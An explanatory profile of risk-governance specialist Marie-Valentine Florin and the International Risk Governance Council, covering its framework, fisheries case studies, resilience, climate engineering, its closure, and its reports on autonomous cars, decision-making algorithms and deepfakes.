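# Marie-Valentine Florin: a career in risk governance and the leadership of IRGC at EPFL

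## Who is Marie-Valentine Florin, and what is risk governance?

Marie-Valentine Florin is a retired specialist in risk governance. Risk governance is the institutions, rules and processes through which many parties, rather than one manager, identify a risk, judge it and decide what to do about it. Florin was managing director of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit foundation that began in Geneva in 2003. From 1 January 2016 Florin was also executive director of the International Risk Governance Center, a unit of the university EPFL in Lausanne that was legally separate from the foundation. The centre stopped work in 2023, and the foundation has since closed.

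### Career before IRGC

Florin earned a degree in public policy and management at Sciences Po in Paris, followed by postgraduate diplomas in marketing strategy, sustainable development and environmental diplomacy. According to IRGC's staff profile, *Marie-Valentine Florin*, Florin spent the first part of their career, from 1984 to 1999, at an international consultancy for socio-cultural research and marketing. From 2000 to 2006, according to EPFL, Florin helped local authorities draw up and carry out sustainable development strategies, and also worked for philanthropic and humanitarian organisations. Florin joined IRGC in 2006, when the foundation was three years old.

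Neither profile names the consultancy or gives Florin's first post at IRGC. A third, from the Aspen Global Change Institute (AGCI), omits the same details. The three share whole sentences, so they probably derive from one text and count as one source. They list no degree in engineering or natural science, which is less surprising for a head of IRGC because the foundation's method formally considers public attitudes to a risk alongside the technical estimate.

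### Why Switzerland created IRGC

IRGC's origins go back to the late 1990s, when a series of crises, rapid technological change and worsening natural disasters had left many people feeling that policymakers were losing control of some risks. Scientists were struggling to supply the certainty that governments wanted. At the start of the new century, a small group of business, government and academic leaders discussed the problem informally at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group concluded that many risks needed a broader approach than management or control, and that a new organisation should work on it.

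The Swiss government took up the idea, and in 2003 its State Secretariat for Education and Research decided to establish the foundation. Charles Kleiber, who headed the secretariat, pushed the plan through. José Mariano Gago, a Portuguese minister of science and technology, was the first chairman of the board. Wolfgang Kröger, a professor at ETH Zurich who had directed research on nuclear safety, became founding rector in 2003, a date the World Economic Forum's *Wolfgang Kröger* confirms. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the Scientific and Technical Council, which drew up the work programme. Christopher Bunting was secretary general, and Florin later succeeded him in running the organisation.

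Swiss public money paid for much of the early work. Companies with large risks of their own also contributed, including the reinsurer Swiss Re and the French electricity company EDF. The first programme, from 2004, had three strands: nanotechnology, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the basic concepts of risk governance. Only the work on basic concepts continued throughout the foundation's life. Most of this history comes from the 2025 account, which Morgan and Florin co-wrote as insiders.

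### How governance differs from management

In ordinary risk management, somebody with authority over a hazard estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, chooses a remedy and explains it to everyone else. *Risk Governance* (Renn, 2011), a set of slides for a workshop in Brussels, calls this sequence of appraisal, management and communication "conventional risk management" and says that most processes go no further. Ortwin Renn, then at the University of Stuttgart, led the development of IRGC's alternative.

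The case for going further, as IRGC (2008) argued, is that neither government nor industry can be responsible for a major risk alone, because each controls only part of the problem. Its definition of risk governance therefore includes all the actors, rules, conventions and processes through which people collect information about a risk, make sense of it, pass it on and act on it. In the journal article *Risk governance*, van Asselt and Renn ask whether this is a major change or just a new fashion. Their definition also emphasises the number of public and private actors who deal with a risk.

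North Sea herring show why the number matters. They migrate across national waters, and a crew that holds back today may leave more for the next boat. In *Fisheries Depletion and Collapse*, a case study for IRGC, Hauge, Cleeland and Wilson (2009) observe that fisheries managers have generally known what to do technically, but have lacked institutions that make people willing or able to do it.

The North Sea herring fishery showed warning signs of collapse twice. During the 1960s the spawning stock fell fast and young fish made up 80% of catches, yet regulators failed to act. The fishery collapsed in 1975–76, and the authorities closed it in 1978 and reopened it in 1981. When the warning signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed tighter quotas, and the European Union and Norway signed an agreement on managing the stock in 1997. By 2003 the herring had recovered without another closure.

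### The IRGC framework, step by step

Renn's team published the IRGC framework, a step-by-step scheme for handling a risk, in a 2005 white paper called *Risk Governance – Towards an Integrative Approach*. (One passage of the 2025 retrospective gives the year as 2003, but its history section gives 2005.) Florin's later contribution was to explain the framework. After a workshop in Potsdam in October 2016, Florin and Bürkler (2017) restated it in simpler terms and with newer examples in *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework*. The booklet appeared under the organisation's name, as IRGC (2017), and according to its acknowledgements, the fundamental concepts were still those of 2005. Most later schemes, such as the international standard ISO 31000, share similar principles, according to the booklet.

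The herring case can illustrate the framework's steps but does not test them, because the managers saved the herring before the framework existed.

The first stage is **pre-assessment**, in which the parties agree on what the problem is before anyone measures it. They settle which risks and opportunities are at stake, who has an interest, what area and period the question covers, which laws and scientific methods apply, and whether there are already signs of trouble. People may define the herring problem differently, since a boat owner with a loan to repay may be thinking about this season's catch and a biologist about the stock in twenty years. IRGC lists warnings that nobody detects or recognises among the most common failures at this stage, and the 1960s catches full of young fish were such a warning.

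**Appraisal** consists of two separate studies. The technical one, the risk assessment, covers the hazard, the exposure of whatever people want to protect, and its vulnerability to harm. Here that means how many spawning fish remain, how fast the fleet is catching them and how much more fishing the stock can withstand. Hauge and colleagues cite an average uncertainty of about 20% for stock estimates in the north-east Atlantic, even with good data, so a count of one million tonnes could easily be off by 200,000 tonnes.

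IRGC regards the other study, the concern assessment, as a key feature of its scheme. Social scientists examine what the affected people believe, value and fear, which biases may affect their judgement, and how they are likely to react. A regulator can learn from this whether crews will believe the fish count and keep to a quota that costs them money now for the sake of fish later.

**Characterisation and evaluation** turn the two studies into a judgement. A risk is *acceptable* if nobody needs to reduce it, *tolerable* if its benefits justify taking it with safeguards, and *intolerable* if no safeguard would be enough. The judgement depends on more than probabilities. IRGC's example is nuclear power, which some countries decided to phase out after the Fukushima accident of 2011 while others kept building plants. In the herring case, the judgement depends on the state of the stock. Light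 fishing of a healthy stock is acceptable, fishing a weakened one is tolerable under quotas, and fishing a collapsed one is intolerable, which is why the fishery was closed in 1978.

**Management** deals with the tolerable risks. Managers draw up options for avoiding, reducing, transferring or retaining the risk, compare them against criteria fixed beforehand, and put their choice into effect. Fisheries regulators, for example, can cap the total catch, limit the number of boats or their days at sea, or close the fishery in the spawning season. Managers also monitor the results, and if later counts show the herring still declining, they have to go back to the assessment and revise the decision.

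IRGC wants different people to be responsible for appraisal and for management, but wants both groups to work together on the rest of the process. In a fishery, for example, the scientists who estimate the stock would not be responsible for the quota. This separation is meant to promote objectivity and clear accountability, but it does not guarantee a good decision. Two years before the Northern cod fishery off eastern Canada collapsed in 1992, scientists had become confident that earlier figures greatly overstated the stock. Managers preferred the offshore fleet's optimistic view and, as Hauge and colleagues recount, set a quota twice as high as the scientists recommended.

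### Communication, stakeholders and context

The remaining parts of the framework apply at every step. *Communication* has to start early and run in both directions. Under IRGC's scheme, fishing crews would hear about a falling fish stock while the options were still open and could report what they were seeing at sea, whereas in many older procedures the authorities decided first and explained afterwards.

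*Stakeholder involvement* means that people affected by a risk or its remedy help to assess the risk and shape the response, partly because they know things that officials don't and partly because they are then more likely to accept the result. The cod case is the obvious objection, since the managers listened to the industry and the outcome was disastrous. IRGC's list of typical failures partly addresses this problem. It includes shutting people out, hidden agendas, and a process so inclusive that it ends in "paralysis by analysis". But it doesn't include guidance on how much weight a regulator should give an interested party that contradicts the scientists, which was the problem the cod managers faced.

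*Context* means the setting for all this, such as the regulatory culture, the capacity of the organisations involved and how far people trust them. The herring recovery depended heavily on it. IRGC's 2017 booklet attributes the success in large part to assessing the concerns of fishermen and industry as well as the science. In the case study behind that example, Hauge and colleagues agree that the industry's support was important, and credit some of it to memories of the first collapse. But they think it was perhaps more important that the fishery had few vessels and companies, and that the fleet had enough capital to plan for the long term. A regulator dealing with thousands of small, indebted boats could follow every step of the framework and still fail.

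### Four kinds of risk

How much of this process a risk requires depends on what people know about it and how much they agree. IRGC distinguishes four kinds of risk, each involving a wider group of participants than the last.

| Kind of risk | What makes it so | Example from IRGC | Response | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Cause and remedy are clear | Car accidents | Routine rules, such as compulsory seat belts | Regulators and industry experts |
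| Complex | Causes are hard to identify and measure | Disruption of large electricity grids | Expert analysis, and safeguards robust enough to hold when the analysis is incomplete | The same, plus outside scientists |
| Uncertain | Data are missing, unclear or poor | Release of new organisms before a full assessment | Precaution, which keeps decisions reversible, and resilience, the ability to recover from surprises | The same, plus affected groups |
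| Ambiguous | People disagree about the risk or about the values at stake | Growth hormones for cattle | Discussion that seeks mutual understanding and, eventually, agreement | The same, plus civil society |

Most real risks combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and the risk of depleting a herring stock is an example. It is complex because natural changes in the sea also affect the stock, so fishing may not be the cause of a decline. Research can partly separate these causes. *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management* cites a 1980 review of the years 1964 to 1978, which found that fishing had been the major cause of the depletion. The risk is uncertain because the counts are imprecise, which is a reason to set a quota with some margin. It can also become ambiguous, because a fishing town and a conservation group may accept the same figures but still want different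 things from the sea, and more counting will not resolve that disagreement.

The label therefore determines who takes part in the decision. An agency that treats a contested risk as simple excludes the public before the discussion starts, while treating a trivial risk as ambiguous leads to months of unnecessary debate. IRGC counts both as governance failures. It also warns that a risk can change character over time, so agencies should review the label.

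Two further categories overlap with these four and became the foundation's speciality. An *emerging risk* is either new or a familiar risk arising in new conditions, such as malaria appearing in northern regions. Nobody yet understands it well enough to choose a remedy with confidence. A *systemic risk* is the possibility that a failure in one part of a connected system will spread and bring down the whole system, as in the financial crisis that began with American subprime mortgages in 2007. In both cases, the organisation that first notices the danger often lacks the authority or knowledge to deal with it alone.

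## What did Florin do as head of IRGC, and why did it close?

Florin headed IRGC for at least eleven years. In that time the foundation moved from Geneva to EPFL, gained a sister organisation there and came to depend on the university for most of its funding. It closed after its leaders struggled to raise money elsewhere and failed to find a partner to merge with.

### From Geneva to Lausanne

Bunting was IRGC's first general secretary, according to Insurance Post's *IRGC go ahead for first general secretary*. Morgan and colleagues do not give the year Florin succeeded Bunting, but Florin was managing director by June 2012. At IRGC's 2011 conference on large industrial accidents, Florin and Renn had already presented a five-step protocol for emerging risks at a roundtable with participants from companies such as Nestlé and Munich Re, from the OECD, and from governments including Singapore's.

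By that time the foundation was almost ten years old, and the Swiss State Secretariat for Education and Research reviewed what it contributed. The secretariat proposed that an institution in the ETH domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, host and support IRGC so that Swiss research and teaching would benefit more from it. ETH Zurich and EPFL were the two candidates. Philippe Gillet, then EPFL's vice-president for academic affairs, indicated that EPFL would create a risk governance centre, and in June 2012 the staff moved from Geneva to Lausanne. A formal agreement with EPFL took effect on 1 January 2013.

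The move changed IRGC's funding. Until 2012 its backers included the research secretariat, Swiss Re, EDF, the Swiss development agency, the energy companies E.ON and ATEL, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea also gave money or help in kind. From 2012, Morgan and colleagues report, most of the funding came from EPFL. Other sponsors still paid for particular projects, but IRGC now depended on EPFL's willingness to keep funding it.

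### One director, two organisations

IRGC's *Annual Report 2017* (2019) describes the foundation and the EPFL centre as "two distinct and independent entities" from 2016 onwards. In its closing notice, IRGC dates the centre's role from 2015, but the annual reports and Florin's staff profile give 2016. Florin ran both the centre, which was part of the university and organised most of the work, and the foundation, which kept its own board and remained under federal supervision.

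Florin managed the centre with an academic director and Gérard Escher, who had helped make the move to EPFL easier. Bruno Oberle, the first academic director named in the annual reports, also sat on the foundation's board, so the centre and the foundation were not fully separate. By April 2020, James Larus, EPFL's dean of computer and communication sciences, had taken over from Oberle.

Oberle called 2017 a year of transition and credited the executive director with guiding everyone through it. He also warned that teaching would take more of IRGC's effort. Florin's team then taught an undergraduate course on risk governance every year, and later courses for doctoral students and executives. The old foundation was still better known online than the centre, with 19,803 website visitors in 2017 against 7,031.

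### What the job involved

According to IRGC, Florin's main task was to ensure that the foundation had effective strategies, partnerships and finances. Florin also led project selection and organisation. IRGC looked for subjects where gaps in rules or institutions were holding back a promising technology and no single discipline or interest group could close them. Morgan and colleagues recall that some people saw IRGC as slowing innovation, which is a little surprising because it chose subjects partly for a technology's promise.

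After choosing a subject, Florin's team usually invited twenty to forty people to a closed workshop and then published a report or short policy brief. Its work on precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and other individual traits, was typical. In November 2017, forty experts met in Geneva to discuss why patients might not trust the collection and use of their data. In April 2018, twenty people from universities, insurers, drug companies, regulators and patient groups discussed whether health systems could afford such treatments. A third workshop, in December 2019, covered how to value the treatments. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), participants were interested in pricing a drug by its benefit over a patient's life, but few health systems were ready to do so.

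IRGC needed sponsors for each of these meetings. The Swiss research secretariat supported the first two, and Health 2030 and the Brocher Foundation co-organised the third. The participant comments IRGC published were mostly positive, though someone from an intergovernmental organisation thought it "a bit premature" to try to measure trust.

Florin also travelled to present the work, and in 2019 alone spoke at or took part in events in Luxembourg, Paris, Bucharest, Alberta, Amsterdam, London and Copenhagen, on subjects from space debris to nanotechnology. That year the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main professional body, gave Florin a fellowship award. Florin also remained on the advisory board of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, an annual survey of the risks that experts and executives worry about. An undated profile lists Florin as a member of the advisory group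 for "Science with and for Society", part of the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme.

### The people Florin worked with

Much of IRGC's expertise came from outsiders who gave their time for years. Morgan, who chaired the Scientific and Technical Council, also chaired the foundation's board by 2018. In November 2013 his department at Carnegie Mellon University ran a workshop on small nuclear reactors with IRGC and the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research institute. Participants filled in detailed workbooks on six reactor designs, recording how far each might help someone divert material for weapons. IRGC took no position on expanding nuclear power and published a related opinion piece under the name of its author, Ahmed Abdulla.

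Arthur Petersen of University College London hosted a conference there in January 2016 on planned adaptive regulation, in which regulators plan from the start to collect data on a rule's effects so that they can revise the rule later. Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, another member of the council, compared regulation between countries, and later compared the United States and China much as IRGC had compared the United States and Europe.

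The European Parliament had commissioned that transatlantic study in 2016. Morgan and colleagues summarise its results as much more mixed than the view, held by many people at the time, that Europe regulated cautiously and America only after harm had occurred. European rules were stricter on genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while American rules were stricter on mad cow disease, trans fats and unpasteurised cheese. The study attributed the common view partly to selective use of famous examples. It recommended that each side use the differences as evidence about which rules work.

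Igor Linkov, of the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center, worked with Florin on resilience and biosecurity. In July 2019 their organisations held a workshop in Lausanne, under a NATO science programme, on the security risks of synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms. Participants discussed the problem that biosecurity officials need to know which techniques are dangerous, but publishing that knowledge may help someone misuse it. They concluded that access to the technology was spreading quickly and that existing policies did not fully protect vulnerable populations. They wanted governments to treat security as an investment and to coordinate internationally on acceptable levels of risk.

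### Resilience and systemic risk

Florin co-wrote some of the work on resilience, a system's ability to recover from shocks. IRGC published a first guide to the subject in 2016, with more than forty signed pieces by different specialists, and a second in 2018. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2018*, Linkov, Florin and the risk researcher Benjamin Trump wrote the second guide's introduction. Florin and Trump also wrote a chapter on resilience to systemic risks. The second guide also covered possible drawbacks, including the danger that resilience will encourage an organisation to take foolish risks.

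The chapter drew on guidelines for systemic risks that IRGC had published under its own name earlier in 2018. Experts had done preparatory work for them at two workshops in 2017 at Renn's institute in Potsdam. The guidelines have seven steps, and the example of a port that depends on coal exports can illustrate them.

1. The port's managers work out which system they belong to, including mines, railways, foreign power stations and climate policy, and where the port stands in it.
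2. They develop scenarios, such as a slow decline in demand for coal or a sudden ban.
3. They decide what they want to preserve and how much risk and uncertainty they can tolerate.
4. Together with the others affected, they draw up a strategy for each scenario.
5. They prepare for unexpected obstacles and abrupt changes along the way.
6. They choose a strategy, test it and carry it out.
7. They monitor the results and adapt.

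The main difference from ordinary risk management is that the managers may conclude that the port cannot stay as it is. The guidelines are meant to help an organisation either keep its system from tipping into a worse state or move it to a better one. That is useful advice for a port with money and time, but a single port has little control over world demand for coal, and following the steps would not change that.

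Florin returned to resilience in a signed letter in IRGC's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), arguing that the Covid-19 pandemic had shown it to be harder to build than many of its advocates pretended. Lockdowns helped health systems recover but caused shocks to the economy and society, so making one system more resilient can weaken another. Florin saw no perfect solution and advised governments to adapt as they learned. Florin also stressed the value of financial reserves, spare capacity, and scientists who admit what they do not know.

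### Climate engineering

IRGC began working on solar radiation modification before the move to Lausanne. This means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. After a workshop in Lisbon, IRGC published a paper in 2010 that called for research into it for two reasons. First, a country facing crop failures and deadly heat might start doing it alone, and without research other governments would not know how to respond. Second, the climate might change so fast that governments would consider doing it together, and without research they could only hope it would work. The board was uncomfortable issuing the paper as IRGC's official view, so it introduced signed reports, which it later used for other controversial subjects.

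Ten years later the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment asked IRGC for a report on how countries might govern such techniques. Four outside experts, Matthias Honegger, Anna-Maria Hubert, Jesse Reynolds and Paul Rouse, wrote the chapters, and Florin presented the report in Geneva in June 2020 with Reynolds and Rouse. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), it recommended that governments treat removing carbon dioxide from the air separately from reflecting sunlight, and that they encourage research into some removal techniques and their responsible use. It also recommended that they explore further rules on reflecting sunlight while remaining neutral about whether anybody should do it.

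Florin set out a personal position in two signed articles in 2021. In the first, published in July, Florin argued for combining emissions cuts, adaptation and large-scale carbon dioxide removal, with more attention to research on reflecting sunlight. "Preparation is not a commitment to implementation," Florin wrote. The second, in December, proposed a way of deciding when spraying particles to reflect sunlight might be justified. Policymakers would first need concrete evidence that it would reduce warming and that the risks were acceptable, along with strict criteria for starting and stopping.

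The usual objection is that the prospect of a technical remedy will weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions. IRGC accepted in 2020 that this worry was legitimate, but thought it could hinder informed public discussion. Florin's distinction between preparing and deploying does not fully answer the objection, because the prospect alone might slow emissions cuts. There is a case for research either way, because even a government that opposes the technique would need to understand it if a neighbour started using it.

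The articles were short partly for lack of money. IRGC said in its 2021 annual report that it had used its series of brief articles because funding for work on reflecting sunlight remained very difficult to find.

### The last large project

In October 2021 Florin's team held a workshop, supported by the Swiss Re Institute, on whether new technologies might harm the environment in ways that their developers overlook. The participants discussed advanced materials, synthetic biology, digital technology, carbon dioxide removal and space technology. Some of these are remedies for environmental problems. Carbon dioxide removal, for example, may be necessary to limit warming, but some methods could damage ecosystems, and the stored carbon may escape.

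In a letter of January 2022, Florin expressed concern that developers were repeating an old mistake by creating technologies that benefit society but damage the climate or biodiversity. The obvious remedy is to assess the damage before companies have invested heavily in a design, but the workshop found that such early assessments were uncommon and that assessors often lacked the data and tools for them. Nobody knows at that stage how people will use the technology. IRGC published a workshop report in 2022, followed in 2023 by a volume on particular technologies and guidance for the people who develop, fund and regulate them. The centre had closed by the end of 2023.

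### Why IRGC closed

In April 2020 Larus wrote that he wanted IRGC to grow over the next few years. Two years later, in his foreword to the IRGC annual report for 2021, he asked why EPFL should support a centre that "does not directly advance the research agenda of its faculty". He answered that a public university owes society more than inventions and economic growth. The pandemic had shown how badly scientists and governments understood each other, he wrote, and IRGC could help to translate between them. His defence was reasonable, but it also showed why IRGC's position was weak. EPFL paid most of the costs, while many of the benefits went to governments and international organisations elsewhere.

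Morgan and colleagues attribute the closure mainly to funding problems. IRGC struggled to find additional funding because it was an academic institution that behaved like a think tank, and because it addressed a broad international audience rather than a particular country or industry. It also had difficulty getting invited to advise national governments, which write many of the regulations it wanted to improve. IRGC explored mergers with several other Swiss organisations without success, and its leaders concluded that they had no viable way to continue. This insiders' account gives no budget figures, and it does not name the possible partners or explain how EPFL reached its own decision.

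The centre stopped operating on 31 July 2023, according to EPFL. The foundation then closed, and its assets went to the Laboratory for Energy Systems Analysis at the Paul Scherrer Institute. The laboratory is using the remaining money to study the risks of the energy transition and to keep IRGC's publications available. ETH Zurich has also closed its risk centre, which suggests that the problem went beyond IRGC's management.

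In early October 2024 the laboratory held a "Reflection Workshop" near Zurich for former participants, including Florin. Florin then helped write the retrospective, which appeared in October 2025.

### How much influence did it have?

The retrospective claims that IRGC influenced both research and policy, but admits that it was difficult to find evidence beyond anecdotes. Its best example is Liu Yanhua, who sat on IRGC's board while he was China's vice-minister of science and technology. He later chaired the country's expert committee on climate change, where he used IRGC's approach to examine climate risks. The retrospective also quotes a former OECD director who called IRGC "the scout before the caravan", meaning that it explored subjects before policymakers did. By this account, IRGC's influence was mostly indirect, since officials adapted its ideas to their own needs, and it is hard to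 tell how much they owed to it.

IRGC found 240 academic references to its publications in 2017, 250 in 2018 and 214 in 2019. In 2019, 39% were to the 2005 white paper on the IRGC framework or the 2017 introduction to it, and another 17% were to the two resilience guides. Researchers evidently valued the general concepts more than most of the reports on particular technologies. The white paper, the most cited single publication, came out the year before Florin joined.

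Some outside researchers have assessed the framework, though the examples here are ones that IRGC chose to quote. Hartmann and colleagues applied it in 2018 to new contaminants in drinking water and found it valuable, with a few modifications, for spotting weaknesses in current practice. In a 2019 literature review, van der Heijden thought the framework pushed regulators to be open about how they choose which problems to fix, but noted that it does not explain how to do this. Florin made much the same point in 2022, writing that IRGC's methods offered no ready-made solutions and were therefore demanding to use.

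Morgan and colleagues think no other organisation has yet replaced IRGC as a neutral international meeting place for discussing risk, but they leave open the possibility that a younger generation will revive it. A newer network called ASRA is building on IRGC's work on systemic risk.

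## How did IRGC come to work on digital technology and AI?

IRGC began a continuous programme on digital technology in 2015, after a single paper in 2012 on social media in emergencies. The programme first covered attacks on computer systems, then computer-controlled machines such as cars and medical devices, and then algorithms that make decisions about people.

IRGC's general reason for this work, given in its summary of the programme, is that the risks of digital technology are closely tied to its benefits, so managing them takes public debate as well as technical solutions. Sponsorship may also have contributed. The reinsurer Swiss Re supported the workshops on cars, algorithms and deepfakes, and insurers need to know who will pay when a machine's error causes a large loss.

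The first workshop, in 2015, compared how analysts assess the risks of terrorism and of cyberattacks. In both cases an opponent reacts to the defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A 2016 report covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. In a hospital, for example, an attacker might publish patients' records, secretly alter them or lock the doctors out.

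### Planned adaptive regulation

IRGC next took up self-driving cars, at a conference on planned adaptive regulation that Petersen hosted in London in January 2016. Cars were a good test of the approach because the technology was changing faster than the rules. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) uses the term only for policies whose designers commit early on to periodic reviews and to collecting the data for them. A law that parliament happens to amend after a scandal therefore doesn't count.

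American air quality rules do count, because the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its limits on the main pollutants periodically. The agency's staff review the research, and an independent scientific committee checks their work.

Morgan gave the conference an example of what can happen without such reviews. Regulators made manufacturers add extra metal to cast parts as a safety margin when engineers did not fully understand casting. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. A similar rule for 3D-printed metal parts would cancel many of the benefits of printing them.

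Adaptive rules also have drawbacks. Kenneth Oye of MIT pointed out that companies like predictability and worry that revisions will only make rules stricter, while regulators are reluctant to reopen standards they fought hard to establish. Morgan and colleagues add the cost of collecting the data, and conclude that regulators should choose carefully where to use adaptive rules.

### Should imperfect cars be allowed on the road?

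At the conference, Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND argued that it would be dangerous to keep self-driving cars off the road until they are practically free of risk, as some people will insist, because human drivers would go on killing people in the meantime. Kalra proposed that the best time to introduce the cars might be when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and self-driving cars would kill 900. If the government waits ten years for a nearly perfect car, 1,000 more people will die than if it had allowed the imperfect ones.

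Kalra also suggested that it might make sense to allow cars that are not yet as safe as good human drivers, because experience on the road would help engineers improve them faster. In the same country, cars that kill 1,100 people a year would cause 200 extra deaths over two years. If the early start allows engineers to halve the original death toll one year sooner, it would save 500 lives.

This assumes that driving on public roads teaches engineers much more than simulations and test tracks do, and that the public will tolerate the early deaths. The conclusions of IRGC's second workshop on the subject, held in Zurich in June 2016, cast some doubt on the public's tolerance. People generally accept accidents caused by human error more readily than accidents caused by machines, so a few early deaths could provoke a backlash that delays the safer cars. There is also a problem of fairness, since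 a pedestrian killed by an experimental car never agreed to take part in the experiment.

Kalra made this argument, although the 2025 retrospective quotes it as a suggestion from the conference report. IRGC's June workshop reached the more cautious conclusion that exceptions to existing rules were preferable to new laws until regulators had learned from real cases, and that companies should share data on accidents. Britain was already doing something similar. Ian Yarnold of the Department for Transport told the London conference that officials had allowed tests by reinterpreting existing regulations, some more than 150 years old.

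In 2016 IRGC considered that fully autonomous driving was not yet ready, at least in terms of safety. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

According to IRGC's *Risk and Opportunity Governance of Autonomous Cars* (2016), Swiss Re and AXA Technology Services supported the Zurich workshop. Participants also identified a danger new to car makers, that attackers could get into a car through the connections it uses to exchange data with other cars and with the road. IRGC's next report, in 2017, was on the cybersecurity of connected vehicles and medical devices. That year it also studied blockchain, a type of record that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can easily alter it in secret. IRGC thought blockchain might solve some well-known problems but noted that it also aroused fear and scepticism.

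### The 2018 workshop on algorithms

IRGC writes that by 2018 it had become increasingly clear that people needed to keep control of AI, at least where it might harm individuals. On 9 and 10 July, about 30 people met at Swiss Re's conference centre near Zurich to discuss algorithms that make decisions. They included computer scientists, lawyers and OECD officials, and about a quarter came from insurance companies. The Swiss Re Institute helped pay for the workshop, and EPFL's Center for Digital Trust helped prepare and run it.

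The result was IRGC's *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018). Kujtesë Bejtullahu Michalopoulos of the EPFL centre wrote it, and Florin and Gilles Dubochet of the Center for Digital Trust contributed and edited. It summarises a discussion and other people's research.

The report focuses on what it calls decision-making learning algorithms (DMLAs), which use machine learning to recommend or make decisions. A programmer writes the rules of a traditional algorithm, whereas a DMLA derives much of its behaviour from data, so even its developers may not know exactly what it has learned. The report describes such systems as still rare outside a few technology companies and governments, but by 2026 businesses and public bodies were using AI routinely.

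The report lists eight risks:

- wrong results that are hard to detect or correct
- faulty software
- threats to privacy
- discrimination
- loss of accountability, when nobody can explain a decision
- loss of human oversight
- excessive surveillance and social control
- manipulation and criminal or military misuse.

A system can learn something true and still mislead. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were more likely to survive. They survived more often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed less care would withdraw the treatment that kept those patients alive.

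Another example, about scale, is SKYNET, a system proposed to the US National Security Agency for identifying terrorist couriers from smartphone data. Its false-alarm rate was 0.008%, so if applied to about 55 million records, it would flag about 4,400 innocent people. If the data also contained 100 real couriers and the system caught every one of them, about 98% of the people it flagged would still be innocent. To decide whether to use such a system, an agency therefore needs to know not only the error rate but also how rare its targets are and what will happen to the people it wrongly accuses.

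#### Humans in, on and off the loop

The report distinguishes three degrees of human control. A person is *in the loop* if the algorithm stops and waits for their decision, and *on the loop* if the algorithm carries on by itself while they supervise and can step in. They are *off the loop* if they cannot take back control, either because the designers provided no supervision or because the action is irreversible, like launching a nuclear missile.

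Being on the loop can fail in practice, though it looks like a sensible compromise. A trading algorithm can place complex orders worth millions in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to check. Even with a slower system, supervisors may lack the context, practice, attention or time to take over when they suddenly have to.

An accident in March 2018 illustrates the problem. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before the impact. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber kept emergency braking disabled while the computer was driving and relied on the human operator to intervene, but it had not designed the system to alert the operator. The problem is now more general,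 because AI agents can take long series of actions faster than a supervisor can follow.

#### Why removing bias is difficult

A company can discriminate without using sensitive information. The office supplies retailer Staples gave online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Low-income customers tended to live further away, so they were more likely to pay the full price. Location was a *proxy* for income, meaning that it carried much of the same information.

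Deleting sensitive categories from the data does not solve this, because the proxies remain. Deleting the proxies too may remove information that the algorithm needs for legitimate reasons. To find out whether a system treats one ethnic group worse than another, a company has to know which group each customer belongs to, so it may have to collect the data that privacy rules discourage it from holding. IRGC asked whether society would accept this and whether the law would have to change, but did not answer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has since partly resolved these questions by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

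#### Adaptive rules or a moratorium?

Amid the excitement about AI in 2018, IRGC preferred adaptive governance to a single, final decision such as a moratorium, because the technology and the organisations around it were still developing. It had explored the same approach for cars two years earlier.

The report cautioned that where the damage might be irreversible, adaptive rules need very careful design, so that people stay in control and can stop a process that is going wrong. Adaptive regulation works by learning from mistakes, which is only possible if society can recover from them. A bank can correct a biased loan system and compensate the people it turned down, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The report does not explain how regulators should identify in advance the irreversible cases, where a moratorium is easiest to defend.

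### Deepfakes

In September 2019 IRGC held another workshop with Swiss Re, this time on deepfakes, which are images, video, audio or text fabricated or manipulated with machine learning. IRGC chose the topic as an example of the misuse of AI. Its deputy director wrote the report, with contributions from Florin and Anshuman Saxena. *Forged Authenticity* (Collins, 2019) cites a count of 14,678 deepfake videos online that year, 96% of them pornographic.

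Aengus Collins sorted the possible harms by who suffers them and what kind of damage they do. The grid includes these examples for individuals and organisations:

| Who is harmed | Reputation | Money | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Intimidation, defamation | Identity theft, extortion | Attacks on politicians |
| Organisations | Damage to a brand | Insurance fraud, manipulated share prices | Fabricated court evidence, faked student papers |

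Collins separated the types less strictly for society as a whole, where the harms include election manipulation, deliberately caused panic and a gradual loss of trust. The "liar's dividend" contributes to that loss. Once people know that deepfakes exist, a dishonest politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

Collins then asked how severe each harm is, how widely it spreads and how well the victim can recover. These criteria suggested giving priority to harms to individuals and to society. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video may suffer for years and have little money to fight it, and governments have no simple way to restore lost trust. An insurance company, by contrast, already has a fraud department that can adapt. Collins presented this ranking as tentative and called for detailed studies of particular sectors.

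The report offers 15 responses, covering risk management, technology, law and society. For example, police and insurers could record whether a case involved a deepfake and send anonymised data to a national centre. Cameras could add a digital signature to each picture so people could later check it against the original. A finance director could use a system that confirms a call comes from the chief executive's device. Lawmakers could ban clearly defined harms, though Collins warned that the broader the ban, the more it would conflict with free speech. Another response is education, though teaching people to doubt everything they see might reduce trust further.

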